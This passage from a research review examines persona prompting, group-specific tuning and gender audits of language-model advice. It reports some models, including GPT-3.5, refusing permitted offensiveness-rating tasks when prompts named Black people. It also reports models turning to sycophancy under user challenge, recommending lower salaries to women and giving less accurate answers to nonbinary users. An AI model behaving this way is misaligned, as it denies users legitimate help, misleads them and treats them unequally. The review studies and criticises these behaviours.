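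Sun, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, also found mixed effects. They asked nine models questions such as how offensive a White person would find a text, and measured the error against the group's average rating. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black raters would find a text but had no effect on GPT-4. For politeness, naming the group made both models worse at predicting Black raters' judgments. Some models, including GPT-3.5, often refused to rate offensiveness when the prompt named Black people. The only genders the study covers are women and men. Its ratings come from the same collection as the offensiveness and politeness ratings in Occhipinti and colleagues' study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

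*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on different data. It tested whether small open models got the direction of group differences right on American survey questions. For example, if women agree with a statement more often than men, the model should be more likely to agree when answering as a woman than as a man. The models were right 57% to 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time, so the real differences were clear enough to find.

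Models that reacted more strongly to a persona prompt weren't necessarily more accurate. In six of eight comparisons between versions of the same model, the version that reacted more strongly matched people less closely. That version always had more training after pretraining, so the training could be the cause. But the training didn't significantly reduce the models' ability to tell which way a group leans, and in Llama 3.1 it helped. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model exaggerate a group's leanings more without making it much worse at identifying their direction.

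### Reward models barely respond

Elle also tried to steer reward models. The prompts contained a short description of the person, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group given as the answer. The gender prompts referred to the sex a person was assigned at birth, as in "I was born as a female."

The three forms had statistically detectable but small effects on opinion match (effect sizes of 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064). Most models matched the groups better without steering. On StereoSet, persona prompts made two reward models more likely to favour stereotyped text and a third less likely to.

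This could make it harder to train a steerable chatbot. If a reward model gives nearly the same scores whichever group the prompt names, preference tuning will tend to reward the same answer for every group. Elle didn't train a chatbot to test this.

### Outsiders' impressions of a group

A more basic objection to persona prompts is that outsiders wrote much of the training text about nonbinary people, so a model told to speak as a nonbinary person may reproduce an outsider's impression of one.

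Wang and colleagues tested this in their study of models as replacements for research participants. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States, some to answer as members of their own group and others to imitate a different group. The researchers told four models, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of a particular identity and answer the same questions. They used six measures to see whether the models' answers were closer to those of the real members or the imitators.

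When asked what it is like to be nonbinary in America, the models answered significantly more like the imitators than like nonbinary people in 16 of 24 comparisons (four models times six measures). On two political questions, they did so in 32 of 48. For White personas, the count was 23 of 24 on the question about their own lives, but only 15 of 48 on politics. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens to groups whose identity outsiders mention more often than members do. White people rarely mention being White, and other people often discuss nonbinary people.

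The experiment is unusual in having a reference group of real nonbinary people, with 100 answers per question. The models often wrote about the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. They missed other experiences and concerns in the human answers, such as one participant's use of both "he" and "they" and another's discussion of misconceptions about who counts as nonbinary.

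Nearly every measure showed less variety in the models' answers than in people's. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five possible positions on a question. Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards the most likely text at the expense of variety. That explanation is doubtful. The usual objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 70% of people give one answer and 30% another, the average loss is

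−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 ≈ 0.61

for a model that reproduces those shares, but

−0.7 log 0.99 − 0.3 log 0.01 ≈ 1.39

for one that gives the popular answer 99% of the time. Pretraining therefore penalizes this kind of flattening. Later tuning is a likelier cause. On a scale where 0 means certainty about one answer and 1 means an even spread, Occhipinti and colleagues' pretrained models averaged 0.919 and their tuned ones 0.274.

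Wang and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to use names typical of Black Americans instead of the label "Black", which often brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, although not all the way. They didn't test this for nonbinary people, whose identity a name usually doesn't reveal. The second was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

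These models are from 2023, so the exact counts are out of date. Lutz and colleagues' results suggest that the flattening persisted in later models, but the researchers had no answers from real nonbinary people and couldn't retest whether the models sounded like outsiders.

### What persona prompts can still do

The best case for persona prompts is that they may contain useful information even when the raw probabilities are badly wrong. Zhou and colleagues corrected overconfident answers by calibration, which adjusts the temperature until the answers are about as spread out as people's. With temperature T, an answer's probability p becomes

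p' = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all answers)

With two possible answers, a temperature of 5 changes a probability of 99.9% to 80%, and 99% to 71%. Fitting one temperature per model to real answers to as few as 32 questions removed most of the extra error in the more reactive versions. The calibrated persona prompts also matched people better than similar prompts that didn't mention the attribute.

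Calibration can't correct a stereotype, though. If a model puts the chance of agreeing at 99.9% for women and 99% for men, women will still be ahead after calibration, even if men agree more often. On the questions that tested the direction of group differences, the calibrated models closed only 12% to 29% of the gap between an even guess and people's actual answers.

Persona prompts can also help a model identify majority opinions, as Llama-3.3-70B did. This is useful if a researcher only wants to know which answer is probably the most common. But if 70% of women and 60% of men agree with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" gets both majorities right without reflecting any difference between women and men. It also leaves out the 30% of women who disagree.

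Exploratory research has lower requirements. Wang and colleagues accept that persona prompts may be justified when they supplement human participants, as in a pilot study, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material. If the aim is only to collect varied reactions to a product, demographic labels may be unnecessary. In their tests, invented personas with details such as a pet and a favourite meal usually produced a wider range of answers than labels for race, gender or age, with less risk of stereotyping a group.

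A researcher planning a survey of nonbinary workers could therefore use persona prompts to find confusing questions or missing answer options. The researcher would still have to survey nonbinary workers to learn what they think, because the share of simulated workers who chose an option would not be a reliable estimate of the share of real workers who would choose it.

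## Does learning from a group's own answers work better than a label in a prompt?

A persona prompt gives a model only the name of a group, so its answers depend on what it learned about that group during training. Developers can instead supply the group's own survey answers, ratings or conversations. This usually brings the model closer to the group's most common answers than a label does. But the gains are modest and uneven, and the extra training can change how the model behaves in unrelated conversations.

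### Ways to supply a group's answers

The simplest way to teach a model from a group's own answers is to put examples in the prompt. Before the real question, the model reads perhaps a dozen other questions with replies typical of the group. The model's parameters don't change.

Retraining a whole model for every group would be expensive, so researchers often train a small adapter for each one, using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

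W' = W + sBA

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many, and one model can switch between groups by switching adapters.

OpinionGPT learns from groups' own answers. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, its developers trained eleven adapters for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, on Reddit forums where people ask a particular group questions. The adapter for women learned from about 20,000 examples from r/AskWomen, and the adapter for men learned from about the same number from r/AskMen. SubPOP (2025) instead fine-tunes models on public opinion surveys to predict how a group's answers are distributed.

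Preference tuning can also use a group's choices. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) used votes on Reddit comments as preferences. They trained one model for many forums and put the forum's name before each question, so their method combines a label with group data.

In Modular Pluralism (2024), a main model draws on a pool of community models and selects the one that best reflects the requested perspective. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, compared it with direct training on a dataset of moral dilemmas, where the task was to decide whether a value such as the right to life supports an action. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Modular Pluralism was right 63.3% of the time and direct training 77.1%. However, Modular Pluralism needs no labelled answers for a new task, and the test was about moral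 values, not demographic groups.

### Tuning on survey answers

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of labels with group data. The researchers steered four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters toward 13 groups of Americans, defined by gender, political leaning, education, income or marital status. They used three methods for each model and group, producing 156 steered versions.

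The group data came from OpinionQA. For each poll question, another language model wrote a casual message raising the topic and replies that each argued for one of the survey's answers. In each training pair, the preferred reply supported the group's most common answer and the rejected reply supported a different one. Supervised tuning trained an adapter to imitate the preferred replies, while direct preference optimization (DPO) used both replies.

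The team trained the models only on questions where the compared groups had different top answers. For women and men, that left 450 questions, with 13,500 pairs for each gender. The test used 265 other questions, and a model's choice was the answer whose replies it assigned the highest probability. The table shows results only for test questions on which the groups' top answers differed, averaged over all the models and kinds of group.

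| Method | Chose the target group's top answer | Chose that answer when steered toward a different group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Label in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Under DPO, the first column rose by 11.5 points and the second fell slightly. Both would have risen if tuning had only taught the models which answers are popular in general, so the models learned something specific to each group. They still missed the group's top answer in about six out of ten disagreements.

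The prompt was a weak baseline because it only identified the user as a member of the group and did not ask the model to answer as one. This made it closer to a demographic cue than to a persona prompt. The experiment shows that group data help, but it may understate how well a well-written persona prompt can work.

The benefits were also unequal. This table gives the share of all test questions on which the models chose each gender's top answer, averaged over the four models.

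| Steered toward | No steering | Label in the prompt | Supervised tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40.8% | 41.0% | 41.6% | 43.6% |
| Women | 39.0% | 39.8% | 47.7% | 48.2% |

The untuned models matched men slightly better than women. DPO improved the match with women by about 9 points and with men by about 3, so the tuned models matched women better. The match with women improved more in all four models. The untuned models also matched Democrats better than Republicans, and that gap roughly doubled after DPO.

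Zhao and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may move models toward some opinions more easily than others, but they didn't test this. They trained each adapter only once, so chance in training could account for part of the difference. They also caution that unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair, since one group's answers may start further from the model's or be less consistent. Giving every group the same amount of data doesn't make a model equally easy to steer toward each of them.

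Because a language model wrote the replies, the adapters learned which answers women tend to choose, but not the reasons women give for them.

### Changes in sycophancy

Training a model to give the answers an audience prefers could plausibly make it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the steered models on conversations unrelated to the surveys. These prompts named no group, so any change in the tuned models had to come from the training.

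One test used 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 200. Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how warmly it affirmed the poster (validation), how fully it accepted the poster's account (framing) and how much it hedged (indirectness). The other tests used factual questions. In some, the user hinted at a wrong answer or doubted the right one, and in others the user responded to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

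The table shows two of the seven measures after DPO, averaged over the four models. The validation scores for the political groups and the genders come from different sets of posts, so they are comparable only within each pair.

| Steered toward | Validation | Questions on which a challenge turned a right answer into a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.93 | 10.1% |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 13.1% |
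| Women | 2.82 | 12.9% |
| Men | 2.76 | 12.0% |

Steering toward Democrats made three of the four models more validating, and steering toward Republicans made all four less validating. The models steered toward Democrats also gave up fewer correct answers under pressure, so they were more sycophantic on one measure and less on another. The differences between the women's and men's versions were smaller, and in one model the men's version gave up more correct answers.

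Of the seven measures, only validation and the two measures of giving in to a challenge varied with the target group more than chance would predict. Averaging all seven would hide much of this variation because the changes partly cancel out. In 9 of the 52 versions trained with DPO, the average barely changed even though at least one measure shifted by more than a standard deviation.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a change in validation doesn't always reflect a change in sycophancy. In one post, someone had left work for five hours to be with a hospitalized grandmother and then argued with a supervisor about a lunch break. The model steered toward Democrats took the poster's side, while the one steered toward Republicans defended workplace rules. The most similar training question asked whether people had reduced their hours to balance work and family, and the two groups' top answers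 were opposite. The models may simply have applied the opinions they had learned.

Another weakness of the gender results is that the models might sometimes have responded to a cue in the post. Human checkers could infer the author's gender from 18% of the posts that the automatic filter had kept.

Supervised tuning had larger side effects than DPO. It reduced hedging in all 52 versions, by more than a point on the five-point scale, probably because the training replies argued for one side without hedging. When users gave misleading hints, accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 points with the label, 5.1 with DPO and 7.6 with supervised tuning. DPO also did better than supervised tuning on opinion match.

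### Reasoning before answering

The adapters learned to favour an answer without reasoning about why the group might choose it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such reasoning helps models predict a group's most common answer. They used the same survey data and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

In their most successful method, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. It receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the quality of the reasoning. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with right answers more likely.

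| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no training | 53.5% | 55.7% |
| Training on answers only | 67.7% | 69.4% |
| Training on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 mini | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| Training with rewards for right answers | 72.3% | 70.2% |

GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial model, scored 66.3% with reasoning but no training. Here too, learning from the group's answers worked better than a label alone, even though the model given only the label was more capable. Copying another model's reasoning was slightly worse than learning from the answers alone.

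Someone who wants to know why a model attributed an opinion to women couldn't rely on its stated reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet read only the rewarded Llama model's reasoning, without being told the group, it reached the same answer 70.3% of the time, down from 79.1% before training. On the moral dilemmas, the researchers found that the reasoning often weighed several perspectives, which may be good for pluralism but can make its conclusion hard to identify.

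These much higher scores aren't comparable to the 40.6% in the previous experiment because Zhang and colleagues counted all questions, including those on which every group has the same top answer. A model can get those right without distinguishing between groups.

### What the most common answer hides

Both experiments reduce a group to its most common answer. Suppose women and men answer a question with three options as follows:

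| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| Men | 40% | 41% | 19% |

The two groups' answers are almost identical, with a total variation distance of 0.01. But their top answers differ, so the question would qualify for the training set. A would then be the preferred answer in every pair for women, and B in every pair for men. A model that learned this perfectly would always answer A for women and B for men, turning a difference of one percentage point into complete disagreement.

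It is unknown how many of the 450 questions were this close. Earlier comparisons found that a model usually matches women and men about equally well, as would be expected if the two groups often answer similarly. If they do, tuning on top answers could exaggerate gender differences while improving the score. Zhao and colleagues say that their method discards disagreement within a group. A persona prompt can also hide that disagreement, but this method removes it from the training data.

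Training on the full spread of answers, as SubPOP does, avoids this problem. For women, the target would be 41%, 40% and 19%, which is almost the same as for men.

### Do the answers fit together?

A model can match the spread of answers to every question fairly well and still miss how answers to different questions are related. If the groups that attach most importance to religion also tend to favour stricter parenting, a representative model should reproduce that connection. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested this by comparing OpinionGPT's adapters with persona prompts, both using Phi-3 Mini.

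The study covered ten groups: women, men, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, and people from Germany, the United States, Latin America and the Middle East. Each steered model answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

The adapters matched people's answers to single questions better than persona prompts did. Their average distance was 0.198 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.219 for persona prompts, and they were closer for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompts made the answers too uniform. When the prompt described a woman, the model gave the same answer all 500 times on nine questions, which never happened with the women's adapter. The adapters often exaggerated the disagreement within a group.

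To test the connections between questions, the researchers averaged each group's answers to each question, which gave ten numbers per question. For every pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of ten numbers. They left out 18 questions without ordered answers, and the remaining 175 gave 175 × 174 / 2 = 15,225 correlations. They then measured how closely the pattern of correlations from each steering method resembled the pattern in the human data, with 1 being a perfect match.

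| Compared with the human pattern | Individual questions | 12 broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Human averages shuffled among groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Prompting did slightly better, but neither method came close to the human pattern. Prompting may have done better because all the persona prompts use one model, while each adapter was trained separately and can drift differently from the others. The ranking depends on the measure. On individual questions, OpinionGPT's correlations were less similar to the human ones in pattern but closer in size, with a typical error of 0.638 against 0.679 for prompting.

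The test uses group averages, so it measures whether differences between groups correlate across questions, not whether one simulated woman would hold a believable set of opinions. Correlation also doesn't measure how large the differences are, so where groups nearly agree, small errors can change the pattern a lot.

Phi-3 Mini was also a weak model to test. Reversing the order of the answer options moved its average answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used both orders equally to offset this, but a model so sensitive to the layout of a question is unlikely to capture subtle connections between opinions. Larger models might do better with either method.

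### Feedback from women and from men

People's ratings of a model's replies are closer to the data that developers use in preference tuning than their survey answers about an issue are. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected such ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Of these, 549 used "she", 510 used "he", 18 used "they" and 18 preferred not to answer.

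Each participant rated five replies to gender-related prompts, such as a question about why women are annoying. They rated each reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotyping. The replies came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. These figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. But agreement within each gender was limited, so there was no single female or male standard for a model to learn. Both women and men scored 0.38 for toxicity on a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

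The team then used DPO to train seven models on equal amounts of feedback from women and from men. Training on women's ratings made replies slightly but significantly less toxic (by 0.035) than training on men's, and had no significant effect on emotional awareness. In similar comparisons, emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with feedback from liberal participants than from conservative ones, and 0.046 higher with feedback from White participants than from Black ones.

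GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' replies, so the results don't show that some groups give better feedback. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its standards may be closer to those of some participants than others. Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the groups evidently judged this quality differently. It would have been fairer to have new participants from each group rate the models trained on their group's feedback.

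How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. About 85% of replies received conflicting ratings, and the researchers tried five ways of handling these conflicts.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One participant's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

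Using only unanimous ratings discards most of the data, which could explain the last result. The amount of data is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority rule, since both leave one rating per reply. Majority rule discards information about how strongly the minority disagreed. A five-point scale also reduced toxicity more than a yes-or-no scale (0.242 against 0.198).

Training on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, while training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced it by only 0.159. Emotional awareness improved by about the same amount either way. Ali and colleagues argue that including more perspectives made the models safer, and the results on disagreement support this for toxicity. The results don't show that a model trained on women's feedback expresses women's views, because the study measured the tone of the replies, not whether they matched women's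 opinions.

The 18 participants who used "they" rated 90 replies in total, too few for a separate comparison. The researchers list the small number of gender-minority participants among the study's limitations.

### Can an online community stand for a gender?

Online forums supply far more text than surveys or paid raters, and in people's own words. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 models could adopt the outlook of forum communities. It contains 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit forums, three of which are about gender: r/AskWomen and r/AskMen, r/Feminism and r/MensRights, and r/AskFeminists and r/MensLib.

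For topics that both forums in a pair discuss, GPT-4o read 50 comments from each forum. It then wrote open questions, with a typical reply from each forum, and multiple-choice questions, with the answer each forum would choose. The researchers steered the models with the forum's name, with twelve of the replies on the same topic, or with both. The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice questions across all 30 pairs.

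| Model | No steering | Forum's name | Twelve examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5% | 60.9% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.9% | 60.7% | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.7% | 59.1% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3% | 62.0% | 60.2% | 59.8% |

The name alone accounted for most of the improvement, and for Claude it worked better than the examples. The examples worked better for the other three models, but their advantage may be exaggerated because GPT-4o wrote the examples and the test questions from the same comments. An example could therefore reveal the answer to a question.

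Fine-tuning on the examples generally worked less well than putting them in the prompt. Qwen2.5 14B, for instance, scored 56.5% after fine-tuning and 60.7% with the examples in its prompt. Each forum provided only a few hundred examples, which may be too few to train on, whereas Zhao and colleagues had at least 13,500 pairs per group.

On the gender questions, GPT-4o mini had the best score with examples, at 60.9%. Chen and colleagues compare the models' overall results with 81% for people, but the gap between models and people is uncertain. The 81% appears to measure agreement corrected for chance rather than accuracy, and people chose between two answers while the models had four.

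Kumar and colleagues found a smaller benefit from naming the forum. They trained reward models on about 707,000 pairs of comments from 37 forums on gender and sexuality, then tested how well the models predicted which of two comments had received more votes. Accuracy was 63.3% without the forum's name and 64.5% with it. Much of what makes a comment popular seems to be the same across all these forums.

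A more basic problem is that people choose which forums to join. People join r/Feminism and r/MensRights because of their opinions, and a man can be a feminist. A model that answers correctly for r/Feminism has learned a movement's outlook, which many women don't share. r/AskWomen is a better source for women's views, but Reddit accounts are pseudonymous, so nobody can confirm that the people writing or voting there are women. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young and English-speaking.

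Forum data can still be useful if researchers check the results against a proper survey. OpinionGPT passes a basic version of this check, because its adapters brought Phi-3 Mini closer to the survey answers of all ten groups, including women and men. The adapters may have done this partly by making the answers more varied, which would improve the match with almost any group. A stricter check would be whether the women's adapter matches women's answers better than the men's adapter does.

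For nonbinary people, a forum has one clear advantage over a persona prompt because its members describe their own lives. However, OpinionGPT has no nonbinary adapter, and the survey that Zhao and colleagues used recorded only male and female. A developer could train an adapter on a nonbinary forum, but without survey answers from nonbinary people, the developer couldn't tell whether it represented more than the forum's most active members.

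## Does a model's advice change with the user's gender?

Unlike deliberate steering, a demographic cue can change a model's answers when the user doesn't want it to. For example, someone who signs a message with a woman's name may be advised to ask for a lower salary than someone who signs the same message with a man's. Researchers have found gender differences in advice about jobs, investments, health and university courses, but their size depends heavily on the model, the cue and the form of the question.

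### How an advice audit works

An advice audit is a swap test on requests for advice, such as what salary to ask for in a new job. Researchers add a cue about the user's gender to the request, then reduce the replies to something they can compare, such as a sum of money, a yes or no, or a list of topics.

The number of replies an audit needs depends on the size of the gap. Let d be the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs roughly

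n ≈ 16/d²

replies per group. If recommended salaries have a standard deviation of $10,000, a gap of $5,000 gives d = 0.5, and 64 replies per gender are enough. A gap of $1,400 gives d = 0.14 and takes about 800. Somebody who tries a question a few times under two names will usually miss a gap that small.

Advice can usefully differ when the difference is based on something the user said or on a fact that depends on gender, such as who can apply for a scholarship for women. The model is stereotyping when it assumes, based on the user's group, a wish or circumstance the user never mentioned.

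It can be hard to tell whether a model's advice depends on gender itself or on circumstances inferred from gender. Suppose a chatbot brings up childcare with women but not with men. Researchers could add to both requests that the user has no children. If the gap closes, it came from an assumption about family circumstances, which the chatbot could have avoided with a clarifying question. If the gap remains, the model is responding to gender itself.

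### Early audits of jobs and names

Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav, in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, used the user's job as a cue for gender. In 2,400 prompts, they asked GPT-4 where a 30-year-old should invest $150,000. They paired jobs with the same income, such as a registered nurse and a web developer who each earned $76,000. GPT-4 gave users in female-dominated jobs less risky advice, in simpler and more patronizing language.

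A user's job is a clue to more than their gender, though. A nurse and a web developer on the same income may differ in job security and pension, which are good reasons to give them different investment advice. This makes it hard to say how much of the difference in recommended risk was due to gender, although it doesn't justify a patronizing tone.

Eloundou and colleagues avoided this problem in OpenAI's 2024 study by changing only the user's name. They also used real requests, 1.1 million of them, which ChatGPT subscribers had sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. The requests covered 66 kinds of task, including career and medical advice. For each one, the team generated replies to users with typically female and typically male names. They then asked GPT-4o whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, without revealing who had received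 which. The score was

net rate = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. Suppose a model suggests an engineering project half the time and an education project the other half, whatever the name. A quarter of the pairs will look stereotyped and another quarter will look reversed, so the net rate is zero.

In a random sample of chats, the net rate was about 0.1% or less. Story writing had the highest rate, at over 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team found no significant differences in the quality of the replies. GPT-4o's judgments on gender were fairly reliable, with a 0.86 correlation to people's average ratings.

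The low rate suggests that blatant stereotypes are rare, but the method would miss subtler ones. GPT-4o judged one pair of replies at a time, and it would probably not call a salary target harmful for being $2,000 lower, since a gap that small shows up only in averages. GPT-4o mini's rates were also about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as in the other set-up, where the text that gave the model the name also said that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

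The study covers only women and men, and only the first message in each chat. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time. The GPT-5.6 system card, a safety report from OpenAI, still includes a test of first-person fairness.

### Negotiating a job offer

The most thorough audit of career advice is *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (October 2026), in which Born, Curhan and Bowles sent 86,000 queries about job negotiations across two studies.

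The first study used 6,000 open-ended requests, modelled on questions that professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. The user stated their gender, was 35 or 45 years old, and worked as a marketing manager, an information systems manager or a management consultant. Men received higher salary recommendations in all six combinations of age and job, by $2,408 on average.

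For the second study, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. This time first names and matching pronouns indicated the candidate's gender, and all the names were typical of White Americans. The models recommended a target salary and a range, then ranked 25 employment terms by priority.

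All four models recommended higher salaries to men than to women. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, with an average of $5,820. Without Claude, the average must have been about $2,500, since each model received the same number of queries. That is close to the result of the first study. The models also suggested wider salary ranges to men. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

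The gaps ranged from d = 0.14 to d = 0.56 relative to the spread of the replies. If the salaries follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen recommendation for a man would exceed one for a woman 54% of the time at the smallest gap and 65% of the time at the largest. A user therefore could not detect the gap from a single reply.

The table shows the largest differences in how the models ranked the employment terms. An odds ratio above 1 means a term ranked higher for women, and one below 1 means it ranked higher for men.

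| Employment term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

If the models put remote work among the top terms for 50% of men, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean they did so for about 70% of women. For equity, 50% of men would correspond to about 38% of women.

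Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men, which leaves only wellness programmes without a difference. This count is less striking than it sounds because moving one term up a ranking pushes others down, and with 80,000 queries even a small shift is statistically significant. The open-ended replies in the first study are better evidence of a real pattern, because the models did not have to choose between terms. They mentioned standard benefits such as health insurance about equally often to women and men, but 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in replies to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in replies to men.

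To test whether the differences followed traditional gender roles, Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). They compared these ratings with how much more important the models made each term for men than for women. The rank correlation was ρ = −0.71, so the terms people linked to caregiving were mostly the ones the models emphasized for women. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 25 terms (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), but even a correlation of −0.45 would be a clear relationship.

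Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average preferences to someone who hasn't stated their own is statistical discrimination, even if the average is right. This answers the possible defence that the models' advice is a reasonable prediction because women on average value flexibility more. They also cite research in which women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike once the long-term cost in pay was clear. A preference for flexibility also wouldn't explain the salary gap, since few people would prefer a lower salary for the same job.

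The audit didn't test whether people follow the advice. If people got exactly the salaries the models recommended, a starting gap of $2,500 with raises of 3% a year would add up to about $29,000 over ten years. The queries were in English and about American jobs, and the researchers can't tell which stage of training produced the differences. They tested only women and men, so the results don't show what the models would advise a nonbinary candidate to ask for.

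### Six ways to reveal a user's group

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* includes nonbinary users and tests whether an audit's findings depend on the cue that signals the user's group. It uses three kinds of cue, each in two versions. The first two, a name and an explicit statement of the user's group, appear either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. The third is an earlier conversation, written either by a real person or by a language model.

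Three of the ten personas were defined by gender, four by race or ethnicity and three by age. The researchers put 1,666 questions to seven models, with five variations of each cue and three replies each time. That makes 1,666 × 6 × 10 × 5 × 3 × 7 = 10,495,800 replies, plus 34,986 without any cue, or about 10.5 million in total.

The questions covered eight tasks. Five were about legal problems, political issues, eligibility for government benefits, whether to see a doctor, and what salary to expect. In the other three, the models judged whether medical claims were true, decided whether the user was at fault in a personal conflict, and wrote texts about political issues.

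Gemma 3 27B's answer to one health question varied with how the user's gender was indicated. Without a gender cue, it answered "yes". When users stated their gender in the message, it answered "no" to women, men and nonbinary people alike. When the cue was a name, it answered "yes" only to men. An auditor who tested only stated gender would have missed the bias against women that appeared with names.

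For each cue, the researchers made 24 comparisons: one each for gender, race and age on each of the eight tasks. The table shows the results for three of the cues.

| Cue | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Group stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation written by a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |

The result for names could be due to chance. At the 1% significance level the researchers used, 24 independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about 21% of the time. Stating the user's group may have a strong effect because a model treats it as a request for personalized advice. That is sometimes a sensible reading, but it means audits that state the user's gender can overestimate differences in ordinary use, where people seldom state their gender before asking a question.

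Earlier conversations are the most realistic cue. They made a difference in nine comparisons, and another cue produced the same pattern in only two of them. However, the researchers used only five conversations per persona and didn't control what they were about, so some of the differences may reflect the topics of those conversations rather than the users' gender, race or age.

Nonbinary personas received significantly different answers from women, men or both on six of the eight tasks. The differences appeared mainly when the prompt stated the user's gender, but also with real conversations. Compared with the other personas, the models

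- were less accurate about medical claims, by more than 5 percentage points relative to men in some cases;
- were less accurate about personal conflicts, by a similar margin;
- recommended medical attention more often;
- said more often that the user could receive government benefits;
- gave more liberal answers to political questions;
- took more negative stances in texts about political issues.

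The drop in accuracy on medical claims is the clearest harm, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who asks. Sending nonbinary people to the doctor more often is harder to judge. It might only be caution, but doctors had checked that the right answers didn't depend on the user's group, so the difference had no medical basis. The more liberal answers suggest that the models inferred the user's politics from their gender.

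Only legal advice and salaries are missing from the list, so the study gives no evidence that models tell nonbinary people to ask for less money. But its models were older than most of those in Born and colleagues' second study, and the newer ones could behave differently. The name cues can't help answer the question either, because the names for the nonbinary persona were merely unisex.

### Gender in a word ending

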